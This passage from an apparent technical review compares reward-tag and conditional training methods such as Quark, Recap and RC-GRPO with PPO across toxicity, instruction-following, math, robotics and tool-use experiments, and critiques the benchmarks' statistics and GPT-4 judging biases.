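| Current model, random token | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
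| Starting model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Current model, best token | Best only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no token | Best only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

The third row gives the results for tags without the feedback loop. The pool keeps growing, but all its responses come from the starting model, so the procedure is close to offline conditional alignment. Toxicity still falls well below the 0.527 that GPT-2 scored on the test prompts, and sampling from the improved model lowers it by a further 0.1. The difference is larger on the second measure, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, which falls from 18.3 to 3.5 percent.

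Sampling with random tokens gives almost the same result as sampling from the starting model, as the theory predicts. The groups are equally large, so a model that has learned them well and receives each token equally often will reproduce the mixture in the pool, and the new samples will be no better on average than the old ones. The loop makes progress only if the model is sampled with the token for the best responses.

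With the number of updates held fixed, sampling more often lowered toxicity and increased diversity. Toxicity fell during training under every token, including the worst, and at each stage it was lower under the better tokens.

More groups had the same effect as a smaller elite fraction. With nine groups, the best token stands for the top 11 percent of the pool instead of the top 20 percent, and Lu and colleagues found that toxicity was lower but the language was slightly worse.

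The KL term made only a small difference. Without it, toxicity was 0.192 and perplexity 13.29, compared with 0.194 and 12.72 for the exact version. The single-token estimate did worse than no penalty, with a perplexity of 13.86. However, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* found the penalty important for the toxicity task, because without it the model could reach low toxicity by writing gibberish. The paper dropped the penalty without harm for summarization and dialogue, where training began from a fine-tuned model with a clearer task.

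### Training on the best group alone

The fourth row of the table gives the closest comparison between reward tags and the cross-entropy method's elite-only refit. The reward, starting model and sampling loop are the same as in full Quark, but the model trains only on the top fifth of the pool. Every training example and every prompt at use carries the best token, so the token no longer distinguishes anything. The procedure then amounts to a cross-entropy method with a growing pool and a KL penalty.

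The elite-only version had much lower toxicity, 0.115 instead of 0.194. But perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92, and bigram diversity, which counts distinct pairs of words, fell from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to the sequences in the top group.

The lower diversity may partly explain the lower toxicity. Suppose that 2 percent of a model's continuations are toxic. If the 25 continuations of a prompt are independent, the chance that at least one is toxic is 40 percent. If all 25 are identical, the chance is 2 percent, although the average toxicity is the same. A model that repeats itself therefore scores better on a measure based on the most toxic of 25 samples.

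The amount of training on good examples also differs. Over 8,000 updates with batches of 128, each version trains on about a million examples. Full Quark draws a fifth of them from the top group, and the elite-only version draws all of them from that group. If both ran for the same number of updates, the elite-only version trained five times as much on top responses, which would lower toxicity and encourage overfitting even if low-reward examples were of no use to full Quark. A fairer test would compare the two versions at the same perplexity, by stopping the elite-only run earlier or raising its KL coefficient.

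The last row of the table makes the comparison harder to interpret. In this version, the model again trains only on the best group, but with no reward token in training or sampling. A token that never changes carries no information, so this version and the previous one should have the same ideal solution. Yet their toxicity scores are 0.263 and 0.115, a gap too large to attribute to chance without good reason, even though each version was run only once.

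Lu and colleagues take the last row as evidence that control codes are useful, but they don't explain how a constant code could help. The new token's embedding may give the model an extra trainable input, which could speed up learning even though the token doesn't distinguish between examples. The two runs may also have differed in some way the paper doesn't describe. The toxicity without a token is close to the 0.291 that Quark reached with samples from the starting model, so sampling again during training may have helped little in this run.

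One of these two elite-only versions has lower toxicity than full Quark, and the other has higher. The experiment shows that selection can raise the reward while greatly reducing fluency and variety. It can't establish whether tagging the low-reward examples prevents this loss, because the result depends so much on a token that should make no difference.

### Quark beyond GPT-2

Later researchers applied Quark to other tasks and models, with mixed results. In *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023) used it to steer GPT-3, whose weights they could not change. They trained only a small GPT-2 model, as an adapter, and multiplied its probabilities for each next token by those of GPT-3. This lowered GPT-3's maximum toxicity from 0.275 to 0.101. On a task that required sentences to contain given keywords in a given order, the share of correct sentences rose from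 37 to 89 percent.

The same paper, which shares its first author with Quark, includes a second comparison with PPO. With a GPT-2 base model, adapters trained by PPO had a maximum toxicity of 0.125, compared with 0.138 for Quark. Perplexity was 12.47 with PPO and 11.94 with Quark. The differences in toxicity and perplexity are both small, but PPO had the lower toxicity here, whereas Quark did in the 2022 comparison.

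*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) extended Quark to several rewards. Its 0.7-billion-parameter model writes an explanation and then answers the question. Each explanation has separate tokens for plausibility, consistency with the right answer, lack of repetition and correctness of the final answer. One version uses all the tokens from the start, and another adds them in stages. On four question-answering datasets, the better version beat supervised fine-tuning by 2 to 9 percentage points in accuracy. A simpler baseline, fine-tuned on filtered data, was within 0.4 points of it on two datasets and about 3.5 points behind on the other two.

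*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* trained a larger model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, to summarize Reddit posts. Quark ranks all responses in one pool, but the paper sampled 96 summaries of each post and ranked them only against one another. It found this change to Quark crucial, because a single ranking would favor the easy posts, just as a common reward threshold does.

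| Model | Reward | Average length | GPT-4 win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.89 | 31 | not reported |
| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | |
| Quark | 3.52 | 49 | 36% |
| Quark with words as tags | 3.58 | 46 | 50% |

Quark earned a higher reward than PPO, but GPT-4 preferred PPO's longer summaries. GPT-4's bias toward length can't be the whole explanation, because the version with words as tags wrote even shorter summaries and matched PPO. The paper also reports that Quark needed about a fifth of PPO's training data. That figure counts posts (19,000 compared with 116,000), but Quark generated nearly two million summaries to choose from over ten rounds.

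Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) report the least favorable result in *AlpacaFarm*, which tests training methods on general instructions. They started from LLaMA 7B after supervised fine-tuning, and used language models prompted to imitate human raters to compare each trained model's answers with those of an OpenAI model. PPO won 46.8 percent of the comparisons, the supervised starting point 36.7 percent and Quark 35.6 percent. Quark's answers were no better than the starting model's, although its rewards had risen during training.

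Dubois and colleagues trained only on the best group, so their experiment tests the elite-only variant and doesn't show how the full set of tags would have performed. They also ran a form of expert iteration, similar to one stage of RAFT, which had a win rate of 41.9 percent. Both methods used a reward model to select good answers to imitate, but expert iteration chose the best answer to each instruction, while Quark grouped answers by their rewards. Together with the summarization result, this suggests that ranking within each prompt matters more for varied instructions than for toxicity, where a score means roughly the same thing for any prompt. The methods also differed in other ways, including Quark's KL and entropy terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking.

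## Did conditional alignment match PPO in its original test?

Conditional alignment scored almost the same as PPO in Hu and colleagues' test and took about a tenth of the computing time. The test used general instructions, which vary far more than the toxicity and sentiment tasks in the Quark paper. But it was small, and the two methods learned from different responses.

### Five models and two evaluations

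Hu and colleagues trained four models from the supervised fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, one each with filtering alignment, reward-weighted regression, conditional alignment and PPO. Conditional alignment and PPO each used about 100,000 samples.

GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 prompts for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 10. Half the prompts came from the Vicuna benchmark, 80 questions for chat models. The other half came from MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues designed to be challenging (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Its 80 questions have follow-ups and cover eight areas, including writing, reasoning, math and coding. The total of 160 suggests that Hu and colleagues used only the opening questions.

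| Model | Vicuna | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional alignment | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 |
| Filtering alignment | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 |

Conditional alignment did better than PPO on the Vicuna questions and worse on MT-Bench. It scored 1.03 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on the Vicuna questions and 0.18 higher on MT-Bench, while PPO's gains were 0.80 and 0.33.

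The researchers also ranked the five models' answers to 100 prompts by hand, leaving out code and math. They gave the best answer to each prompt 5 points and the worst 1. Conditional alignment came first, followed by PPO, filtering alignment, supervised fine-tuning and reward-weighted regression.

Filtering alignment beat supervised fine-tuning in this ranking, although its average GPT-4 score was lower. It also came out ahead when Hu and colleagues converted the same GPT-4 scores into ranks. A model can rank higher despite a lower average if it usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot. For example, if filtering alignment scored 0.5 points higher on three prompts and 4 points lower on a fourth, it would rank higher on three of the four, but its average would be 0.63 points lower.

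### A gap of 0.04 points

Conditional alignment scored about 6 points more than PPO in total across the 160 prompts. If GPT-4 had scored seven of conditional alignment's answers one point lower, PPO would have been ahead.

Hu and colleagues don't state how much the scores varied between prompts, but a rough calculation is possible. They print three examples in which conditional alignment beat PPO by 0.5, 2 and 0 points. Suppose the difference had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across all prompts. The 95 percent margin of error for the average would then be

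$$1.96 \times \frac{1.5}{\sqrt{160}} \approx 0.23$$

so the result would be compatible with conditional alignment being anywhere from 0.19 points worse than PPO to 0.27 points better. For a single benchmark of 80 prompts, the margin would be 0.33, which is larger than either method's lead. The gain of 0.61 points over supervised fine-tuning is more secure. Even with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, its margin would be only 0.39.

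*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same first author, reports standard errors for a similar test. It describes two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with nearly the same PPO settings and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of a supervised fine-tuned model on 160 prompts from the same two benchmarks. PPO won 63.5 percent of its comparisons and DPO won 60.1 percent, each with a standard error of 3.8 points. A test of this size can show that training helped, but it can't reliably rank two methods this close.

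These margins account only for the choice of prompts. Each method's score comes from a single trained model, and retraining with a different random seed would change the score somewhat. The main text of the 2023 paper reports no repeated seeds, measures of variance or training curves. Hu and colleagues argue that their methods train more stably than PPO because the loss is simple, but they did not measure stability.

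An earlier version of the paper called the method Decision Transformer, after the return-conditioned policy it resembles, and concluded that it did slightly better than PPO. The GPT-4 scores are the same in both versions, but the later abstract calls the two methods comparable, which fits the data better.

### The judge's instructions

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 all five answers to a question in a single prompt. They labelled each answer with its abbreviated training method, such as "Assistant PPO", and listed conditional alignment first, PPO second and supervised fine-tuning last. All the outputs they print follow this order. They asked GPT-4 to ignore the order, names and length of the answers, and to explain its evaluation before giving scores.

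Such an instruction doesn't remove the effect of order. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to the same 80 Vicuna questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, with a prompt that also told it to ignore the order. Vicuna won 51.3 percent of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8 percent when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 of the 80 questions. When Vicuna faced a clearly weaker model, the verdict changed on only four. The order mattered most when the two scores were within a point of each other, as the averages for conditional alignment and PPO are. Asking for the explanation first, as Hu and colleagues did, raised GPT-4's agreement with human verdicts from 52.7 to 56.5 percent.

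Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 favored the first of two similar answers in 30 percent of cases and the second in 5 percent. That would suggest an advantage for conditional alignment, but the bias can run the other way when a judge sees a whole list. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) had two other language models rank sets of five responses by how funny they were. One model put the first response last in 39 percent of cases and the other did so in 67 percent, while chance would give 20 percent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of judging a list and found the most position bias when the judge ranked all the responses directly.

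More recent judges still have this problem to different degrees. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance. We can't tell which model the order helped without testing GPT-4 on Hu and colleagues' own prompt. Hu and colleagues could have rotated the answers through all five positions and averaged the scores, which would have taken 800 GPT-4 calls instead of 160.

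The names could also have affected the scores, since GPT-4 had probably read about PPO and supervised fine-tuning during training. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) put true and false authors' names on blog posts by three language models. The labels moved quality ratings by up to 12 percentage points. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate selections of story elements on a 7-point scale, using labels that didn't name a model. Labeling a selection as the judge's own work instead of another model's raised its average score by about 0.4 points. This is roughly ten times the gap between conditional alignment and PPO, although the scales differ. Neither experiment used the names of training methods, so the size of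 any effect on Hu and colleagues' scores is unknown.

### Helpful answers and true answers

Both evaluations largely ignored whether the answers were true. In their own ranking, Hu and colleagues considered richness of content, clarity of presentation and friendliness of tone. They chose these criteria because the reward model's training data emphasized helpfulness, and they deliberately did not check for truthfulness. GPT-4's instructions listed helpfulness, relevance and level of detail.

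One of the printed examples shows the effect. Both models were asked to reason step by step about how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditional alignment model answered about 200 million and cited a report by the International Telecommunication Union. The PPO model answered 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute, and cited a market research firm. The two estimates differ by a factor of four, and neither model worked through a calculation. GPT-4 gave conditional alignment 9 points and PPO 7, and praised the first answer for its detail.

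GPT-4 is also a weak judge of math without a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. With a reference solution, the number fell to 3. Ten of the 80 MT-Bench questions are about math, and Hu and colleagues' prompt had no place for a reference solution.

Answer length may also have affected the scores, mainly the gap between the two best models and the rest. Asked whether society should prioritize job creation or technological progress, the reward-weighted model replied only "Technological progress" and scored 4. The supervised model wrote one short sentence and scored 5.5, conditional alignment wrote a paragraph and scored 8.5, and PPO wrote a numbered list with a conclusion and scored 8. The longer answers cover more of the question, so a preference for them isn't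 necessarily a bias. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in other words, GPT-4 preferred the padded answer only 9 percent of the time.

Hu and colleagues found a very high correlation between GPT-4's evaluation and their own. This makes it less likely that the order or the names in the prompt determined the whole result. However, they don't mention hiding the methods' names during their own ranking. A fluent, detailed but wrong answer could also do well in both evaluations.

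### Weak settings for the other offline methods

The paper's abstract also claims that conditional alignment outperforms the other offline methods. In this test it beat them by at least a point, but the other two methods ran with settings that targeted little improvement.

If the scores were normally distributed, the target for filtering alignment was only 0.8 above the average of the data, and the target for reward-weighted regression only 0.2 above it. Conditional alignment used a tag of 5.0, which lay beyond most of the data. Keeping only the top tenth of responses would raise the target for filtering alignment to 1.75 above the average, but would leave about 10,000 responses to train on. Reward-weighted regression would need a $\beta$ of about 0.57 instead of 5 to reach the same target, and a response with a score of 2.5 would then count about 80 times as much as one with a score of 0.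 Hu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering alignment and reward-weighted regression may need more tuning.

Because its weights ranged only from 0.61 to 1.65 for most responses, reward-weighted regression came close to plain supervised training on the whole mixture of good and bad responses. The resulting model scored 0.83 points lower than the model it started from. Conditional alignment used the same responses and almost the same loss, plus the tag, and its model scored 0.61 points higher than the starting model. This 1.44-point difference is the paper's best evidence that the tag itself helps. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the weights were not exactly equal, but they slightly favored good responses, which should have helped the model without tags.

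### Different training data for PPO

Conditional alignment trained on the offline dataset, which included answers by people and by a stronger language model, while PPO trained on answers that the 8-billion-parameter model generated itself. Conditional alignment could therefore learn from answers that that model would rarely have produced. If the reward model tended to score the stronger model's answers highest, a high tag would partly label the source, like the "GPT4" label in OpenChat.

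This difference doesn't explain everything. The other two offline methods used the same responses and did worse than supervised fine-tuning. PPO's starting model had also been trained on part of this data, because some of the responses came from the supervised stage. PPO had another advantage, since it was trained on rewards for the current model's mistakes and conditional alignment wasn't. A cleaner comparison would have trained conditional alignment on scored samples from the supervised model, so that both methods had to improve on the same model's responses.

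It is also unclear how good the PPO baseline was. Hu and colleagues list one set of PPO settings and don't describe a search for better ones. PPO's 100,000 samples give about 780 updates, the same number as for conditional alignment. Hu and colleagues write that PPO took 730 GPU hours to converge, but they don't show a training curve, so readers can't check whether its reward had stopped rising.

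For comparison, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NeMo-Aligner*, used PPO to train a 70-billion-parameter model with NVIDIA's later alignment software. Its MT-Bench score rose by 0.17, from 7.96 to 8.13. Hu and colleagues' PPO baseline gained more, 0.33, so it was not obviously broken. But the later run began with a much stronger model, and a newer version of GPT-4 judged it.

### How much computing time did it save?

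Conditional alignment took 65 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 730 for PPO. An earlier version of the paper gives 90 for conditional alignment, which included generating about 33,000 responses and scoring the data. The later version describes a dataset of existing responses, which probably explains the lower figure.

Hu and colleagues give three reasons why PPO used more computing resources in the earlier version. Its models had to wait for one another's results. It also had to generate all 100,000 responses, one token at a time. Finally, memory limits forced the system to split PPO's models across four processors, which made each calculation less efficient, while the offline methods generated responses with the whole model on one processor.

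They also acknowledge that their PPO system was at an early stage. It didn't use asynchronous generation, for example, which lets other work continue while the policy writes. *OpenRLHF* provides timings for two faster systems on a 7-billion-parameter model. Scaled up from 1,024 prompts to 100,000, they compare as follows:

| Training run | Model size | GPU hours per 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
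| PPO, Hu and colleagues (2023) | 8 billion | 730 |
| PPO, optimized DeepSpeed-Chat | 7 billion | 371 |
| PPO, OpenRLHF | 7 billion | 205 |
| Conditional alignment, Hu and colleagues (2023) | 8 billion | 65 |

The comparison is rough because the processors were a variant of the A100 and response lengths may have differed. Still, it suggests that better software alone could reduce the ratio from 11 to 1 to about 3 to 1. Generation took 263 of OpenRLHF's 471 seconds, while updating the policy and critic took 171. The updates alone would take about 74 GPU hours for 100,000 prompts, slightly more than the whole conditional alignment run.

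Later systems also reduced the waiting. In Shen and colleagues' runs on 12 to 48 machines, each step took between 30 and 190 seconds, and the policy spent less than a tenth of a second of that waiting for the critic. Generation still took more than half of each step. *OPPO* (2025) describes a way to overlap generation with scoring. With this method, PPO ran 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as a standard implementation and reached the same rewards.

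Conditional alignment should still take less compute than PPO on any of these systems as long as suitable responses already exist, because it needs no critic and generates nothing during training. But the 65 hours don't include the work of writing those responses. People and a stronger model had already written them, whereas PPO needs only the prompts.

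## How have reward tags compared with policy-gradient training in later work?

Hu and colleagues' comparison relied on GPT-4 to judge each answer. Math problems allow a stricter test because a program can check the final answer. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) used such problems to compare PPO with a tagged model and with expert iteration, which here means repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions.

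### Tagging the steps of a math solution

The experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on worked solutions, then applied the three methods.

For expert iteration, the model wrote 96 solutions to every training problem. The researchers discarded wrong and duplicate solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. Accuracy stopped improving after two rounds. PPO started from the supervised model, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. It sampled 1,024 solutions at a time, four per problem. Without a KL coefficient of 0.05, the model collapsed after about a hundred updates.

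The tagged model needed more preparation. The researchers split solutions written by the best expert-iteration model into lines, and the same model then completed the solution several times from the end of each line. They tagged a line "[GOOD]" if at least half of these completions reached the right answer, and "[BAD]" otherwise. They balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and trained the pretrained model to predict each line from its tag. At test time, the model wrote one line at a time, each after a "[GOOD]" tag.

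The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with a single answer and the percentage solved by at least one of 96 answers. The last row uses a learned reward model that estimates whether a solution is correct.

| Training | 7B, one answer | 13B, one answer | 7B, any of 96 | 13B, any of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
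| Step tags | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |
| PPO, checked final answer | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
| PPO, learned reward model | 46 | 51 | 79 | 83 |

With one answer per problem, step tags and PPO tied. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, and a one-point difference is not meaningful. With 96 answers per problem, the smaller tagged model scored 4 to 6 points lower than PPO, while the larger one scored about the same.

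The tie makes the tags look more effective than they were, because the tagged model learned from solutions by the expert-iteration model, which was already better than any of the PPO models. The tagged model ended up below the expert-iteration model at both sizes, so a developer who had those solutions would have done better to skip the tags and keep the expert-iteration model.

PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 sampled solutions, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's memory use slowed generation and forced smaller batches. The tagged model must have used the most samples, since it required the finished expert-iteration model and then several completions of every line. Havrilla and colleagues expected that expert iteration could work with far fewer samples. They reduced the number of solutions per problem from 96 to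 4 in another experiment, which started without supervised fine-tuning and did not include the tagged method. Expert iteration then needed about as many samples as PPO, and its accuracy fell by only a few points.

They offer two reasons why the simpler methods kept up with PPO. One is that math involves no outside randomness, so the same solution always gets the same grade. Earlier theory suggests that return-conditioned training works well in such settings and that PPO has more of an advantage when outcomes are partly random. The other is that none of the methods explored much, so they may all have learned from similar solutions, which would make the choice of method matter little. A 7-billion-parameter model with only half the supervised training solved 76 percent of the problems at least once in 96 attempts, compared with 80 percent for expert iteration. Reinforcement learning mostly made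 the model's first answer more reliable and helped it solve few new problems.

This explanation fits the models and training runs of its time. Llama 2 solved about half of the problems, while GPT-4 already solved 91 percent. The PPO runs lasted 4,000 updates. The tie may not extend to harder problems or longer training, where a method that finds new solutions has more to gain. The reward was also always correct. Havrilla and colleagues expect PPO to have an advantage when the reward model is unreliable, because its clipping and KL penalty keep the policy near its starting point.

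### Why did the step tags teach so little?

When the researchers ran the tagged model without supplying a tag, it often wrote "[BAD]", followed by a valid step and eventually the correct answer. They concluded that it hadn't learned the difference between good and bad steps. The effect of changing the mix of labels supports this conclusion. Results were worst with an even balance of good and bad labels and improved with a larger share of good ones.

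The labeling rule may be partly to blame. A line's tag depends on how often the model succeeds from that point, which reflects the problem's difficulty as well as the line's quality. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20 percent of the time. A correct first line might raise its chances to 25 percent, but the line still gets "[BAD]" because most completions fail. On an easy problem, a clumsy line gets "[GOOD]" because the model usually recovers. The tag then adds little to what the model could infer from the problem itself.

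A label based on the change in the success rate would avoid this. The correct first line would count as good because it raised the rate from 20 to 25 percent. This change is the advantage, which PPO estimates with its critic.

### Tagging robot actions by their advantage

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage tags to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, the model mentioned earlier with the improvement guarantee. This vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot's arms. Amin and colleagues call their training procedure Recap.

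Recap first trains a value function, a smaller network that predicts from the images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task is done. Each step has a reward of −1, so a value of −800 means that the network predicts success after 800 more steps. People label every attempt as a success or a failure, and failed attempts end with a large penalty. The network learns from the results of recorded attempts to output probabilities for 201 ranges of values, and the average of this distribution is the value. Recap rescales the values for each task to between −1 and 0 so that long and short tasks are comparable.

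During fine-tuning, the advantage of an action compares the predictions 50 steps apart:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V_{t+50} - V_t$$

Suppose that before an action the network predicts 800 remaining steps (unscaled), and 50 steps later it predicts 700. The advantage is −50 − 700 + 800 = 50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If the later prediction is 780, the advantage is −30. An action that wastes time can have a negative advantage even in a successful attempt.

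The researchers convert this number into a text tag, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and place it before the action in the model's input. They set a separate threshold for each task, usually so that about 40 percent of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they chose about 10 percent, because human demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy. When they run the robot on a task, they always use the positive tag.

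The procedure then runs as a loop, much like Quark's:

1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks, with tags from a first value function.
2. It trains on demonstrations of the target task, all tagged positive.
3. The robot attempts the task. On some tasks, a human operator takes over when it makes a mistake, and these corrections always get the positive tag.
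4. The new attempts join the earlier data. The researchers retrain the value function, recompute the tags and retrain the policy. Both networks start again from their pretrained versions, which the researchers found useful for preventing drift.

For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without human corrections. The success rate passed 90 percent after the first round. Throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, had risen by 50 percent after the second. For box assembly, each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Throughput fell after the first round but doubled after the second. On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the data from the robots more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

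These gains come from the whole procedure, including new data and, on most tasks, human corrections, so they don't show how reward tags compare with another way of learning from the same attempts.

### Tags against PPO and weighted regression on the same data

For that comparison, Amin and colleagues used the data behind their final T-shirt model to train two alternatives, one with PPO and one with advantage-weighted regression, which is reward-weighted regression with the advantage in place of the reward.

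Recap had by far the highest throughput. Neither alternative improved much on the model trained only on demonstrations. Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. The paper shows these results in a chart, without exact figures in the text.

PPO normally generates new samples after every few updates, but real robots are too slow for that, so here it had to learn from attempts by people and earlier policies. Its probability ratios are only informative while the policy stays close to the one that produced the data. The researchers found ordinary clipping hard to use and replaced it with a different constraint on the ratio. Training was stable only when this constraint was very tight, and the policy then improved little.

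PPO also needs the probability of each action. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ produces continuous movements through flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. The probability of the resulting movement is hard to compute exactly, so the PPO baseline used an approximation. The tagged model doesn't need this probability, because its loss only measures how well it reproduces the recorded movement.

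The methods also started from different models. The tagged policy came from a model that had seen advantage tags throughout pretraining, while the two alternatives started from the related $\pi_{0.6}$, which had not. Amin and colleagues say the alternatives had a slight advantage because they used better data, collected while running Recap, but the difference in pretraining could easily outweigh that. Starting all three methods from the same model would have separated the effect of the tags from that of pretraining.

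The experiment is good evidence for using tags when new data are hard to collect and the model can't compute exact probabilities. A language model can generate thousands of new responses in minutes and compute the probability of every token, so PPO has neither problem there. The result for weighted regression is more relevant to language models because that method, like tagging, is designed to learn from stored data.

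### Two kinds of robot tag

*RePO-VLA*, later work by a different team (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compares a reproduction of Recap with a new training method. The new method also uses tags, but each tag is a number from 0 to 1 for progress instead of a positive or negative label. The comparison includes no policy-gradient method.

Both methods trained the same model, $\pi_{0.5}$, for the same number of steps and with equal budgets for collecting recovery data. Two robot arms then poured water and folded a towel. In half the trials, a person disturbed the robot once, for example by moving an object or making it slip. The operator did not know which method was running. Success rates, in percent, were as follows:

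| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ before the added training | 35 | 20 |
| Recap, smaller dataset | 55 | 30 |
| Recap, larger dataset | 75 | 60 |
| RePO-VLA, larger dataset | 70 | 65 |

Each figure combines ten trials on each of two tasks, so one trial changes it by 5 points. The training data also differed. Recap's came from the model's own attempts, while RePO-VLA's team deliberately caused failures and recorded how to recover from them. Liufu and colleagues state that the results don't establish either method as better overall. They tested only Recap's learning step, without its loop of collecting new attempts.

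The paper's towel-folding tests give clearer evidence about the tags themselves. The researchers trained the model twice on the same mixture of successes, failures and recoveries, once with the progress value and once without. Across disturbed and undisturbed trials, the tagged model succeeded 14 times out of 20 and the untagged one 4 times. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, although it covers only one task. In another test, the model succeeded in 22 of 30 trials when asked for the highest value and in 14 of 30 when asked for the lowest. The tag affected behavior, but the model still folded the towel almost half the time when asked for the lowest value.

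Liufu and colleagues also tried a method that filters or weights the training examples by estimated progress. It succeeded in 7 of 20 trials. As in the Physical Intelligence experiment, weighting did worse than tagging, but this method used its own progress estimator, and errors in its estimates may account for part of the difference.

### Mixing tags within a GRPO group

Reward tags can also be used within policy-gradient training. RC-GRPO, Zhong and colleagues' method with success and failure tokens, does this to address a weakness of GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward.

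Such groups are common. Zhong and colleagues used groups of five attempts. A model that completes a task 90 percent of the time succeeds in all five with a probability of $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, and a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time fails all five just as often.

Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations can make the problem worse, because it teaches the model to repeat the same sequence of actions. If the model's divergence from the expert's choice is at most $\varepsilon$ nats at each of $T$ steps, then all $G$ attempts follow the expert exactly with a probability of at least

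$$e^{-GT\varepsilon}$$

With five attempts, ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ (choosing the expert's action about 99 percent of the time), this probability is 61 percent. Zhong and colleagues call this a "paradox of perfection".

Once fine-tuning has taught the model what the tokens mean, RC-GRPO mixes them within each group. Every attempt gets the success token with probability $p$ and the failure token otherwise. If the average rewards under the two tokens are $\mu_h$ and $\mu_l$, the variance of the reward is at least

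$$p(1-p)(\mu_h - \mu_l)^2$$

Suppose the model succeeds 90 percent of the time with the success token and 10 percent with the failure token, and each attempt is equally likely to get either token. Attempts then succeed half the time overall, and the chance that all five have the same result is 6 percent, down from 59 percent with the success token alone.

A wider range of rewards doesn't guarantee useful learning, though. Suppose a group has three attempts with the success token, which all succeed, and two with the failure token, which both fail. The advantages are +0.82 for the successes and −1.22 for the failures, so the group provides a training signal. But the model already succeeded every time with the success token, the only one it receives in use, so training on this group mainly teaches it to succeed even with the failure token. That may help, since the same weights serve both tokens,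 but the variance formula doesn't measure whether it does. If the model fails a task whichever token it receives, mixing the tokens doesn't help.

Tokens can also create variety without prompting the model to fail. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) added tokens for different styles of movement to GRPO training for robots. The average success rate on a simulated benchmark was 98.2 percent, compared with 96.8 percent for ordinary GRPO.

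### How much did the tags add to GRPO?

Zhong and colleagues tested RC-GRPO on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model operates simulated software such as a file system. An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if it makes all the required calls and leaves the system in the correct final state. The tagged fine-tuning used equal numbers of expert solutions and failed attempts by Qwen2.5-7B. The test set has 80 tasks, so each is worth 1.25 points.

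| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25% | 0% |
| Ordinary | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Ordinary | GRPO with tags | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Tagged | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Tagged | GRPO with tags | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the gain came from the tagged fine-tuning, which added 20 solved tasks for Qwen and 9 for Llama when followed by ordinary GRPO. Using tags during GRPO as well added another 9 for Qwen and 2 for Llama. Using tags only during GRPO didn't help either model, presumably because neither had learned what the tags meant.

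Qwen's 25-point gain from tagged fine-tuning has a margin of error of about 15 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. Its further 11-point gain from tags during GRPO has a margin of about 12 points, so chance could explain it. Chance could also explain Llama's gain of two tasks. Llama may have benefited less partly because the failed attempts in the training data came from Qwen, and Llama makes different mistakes.

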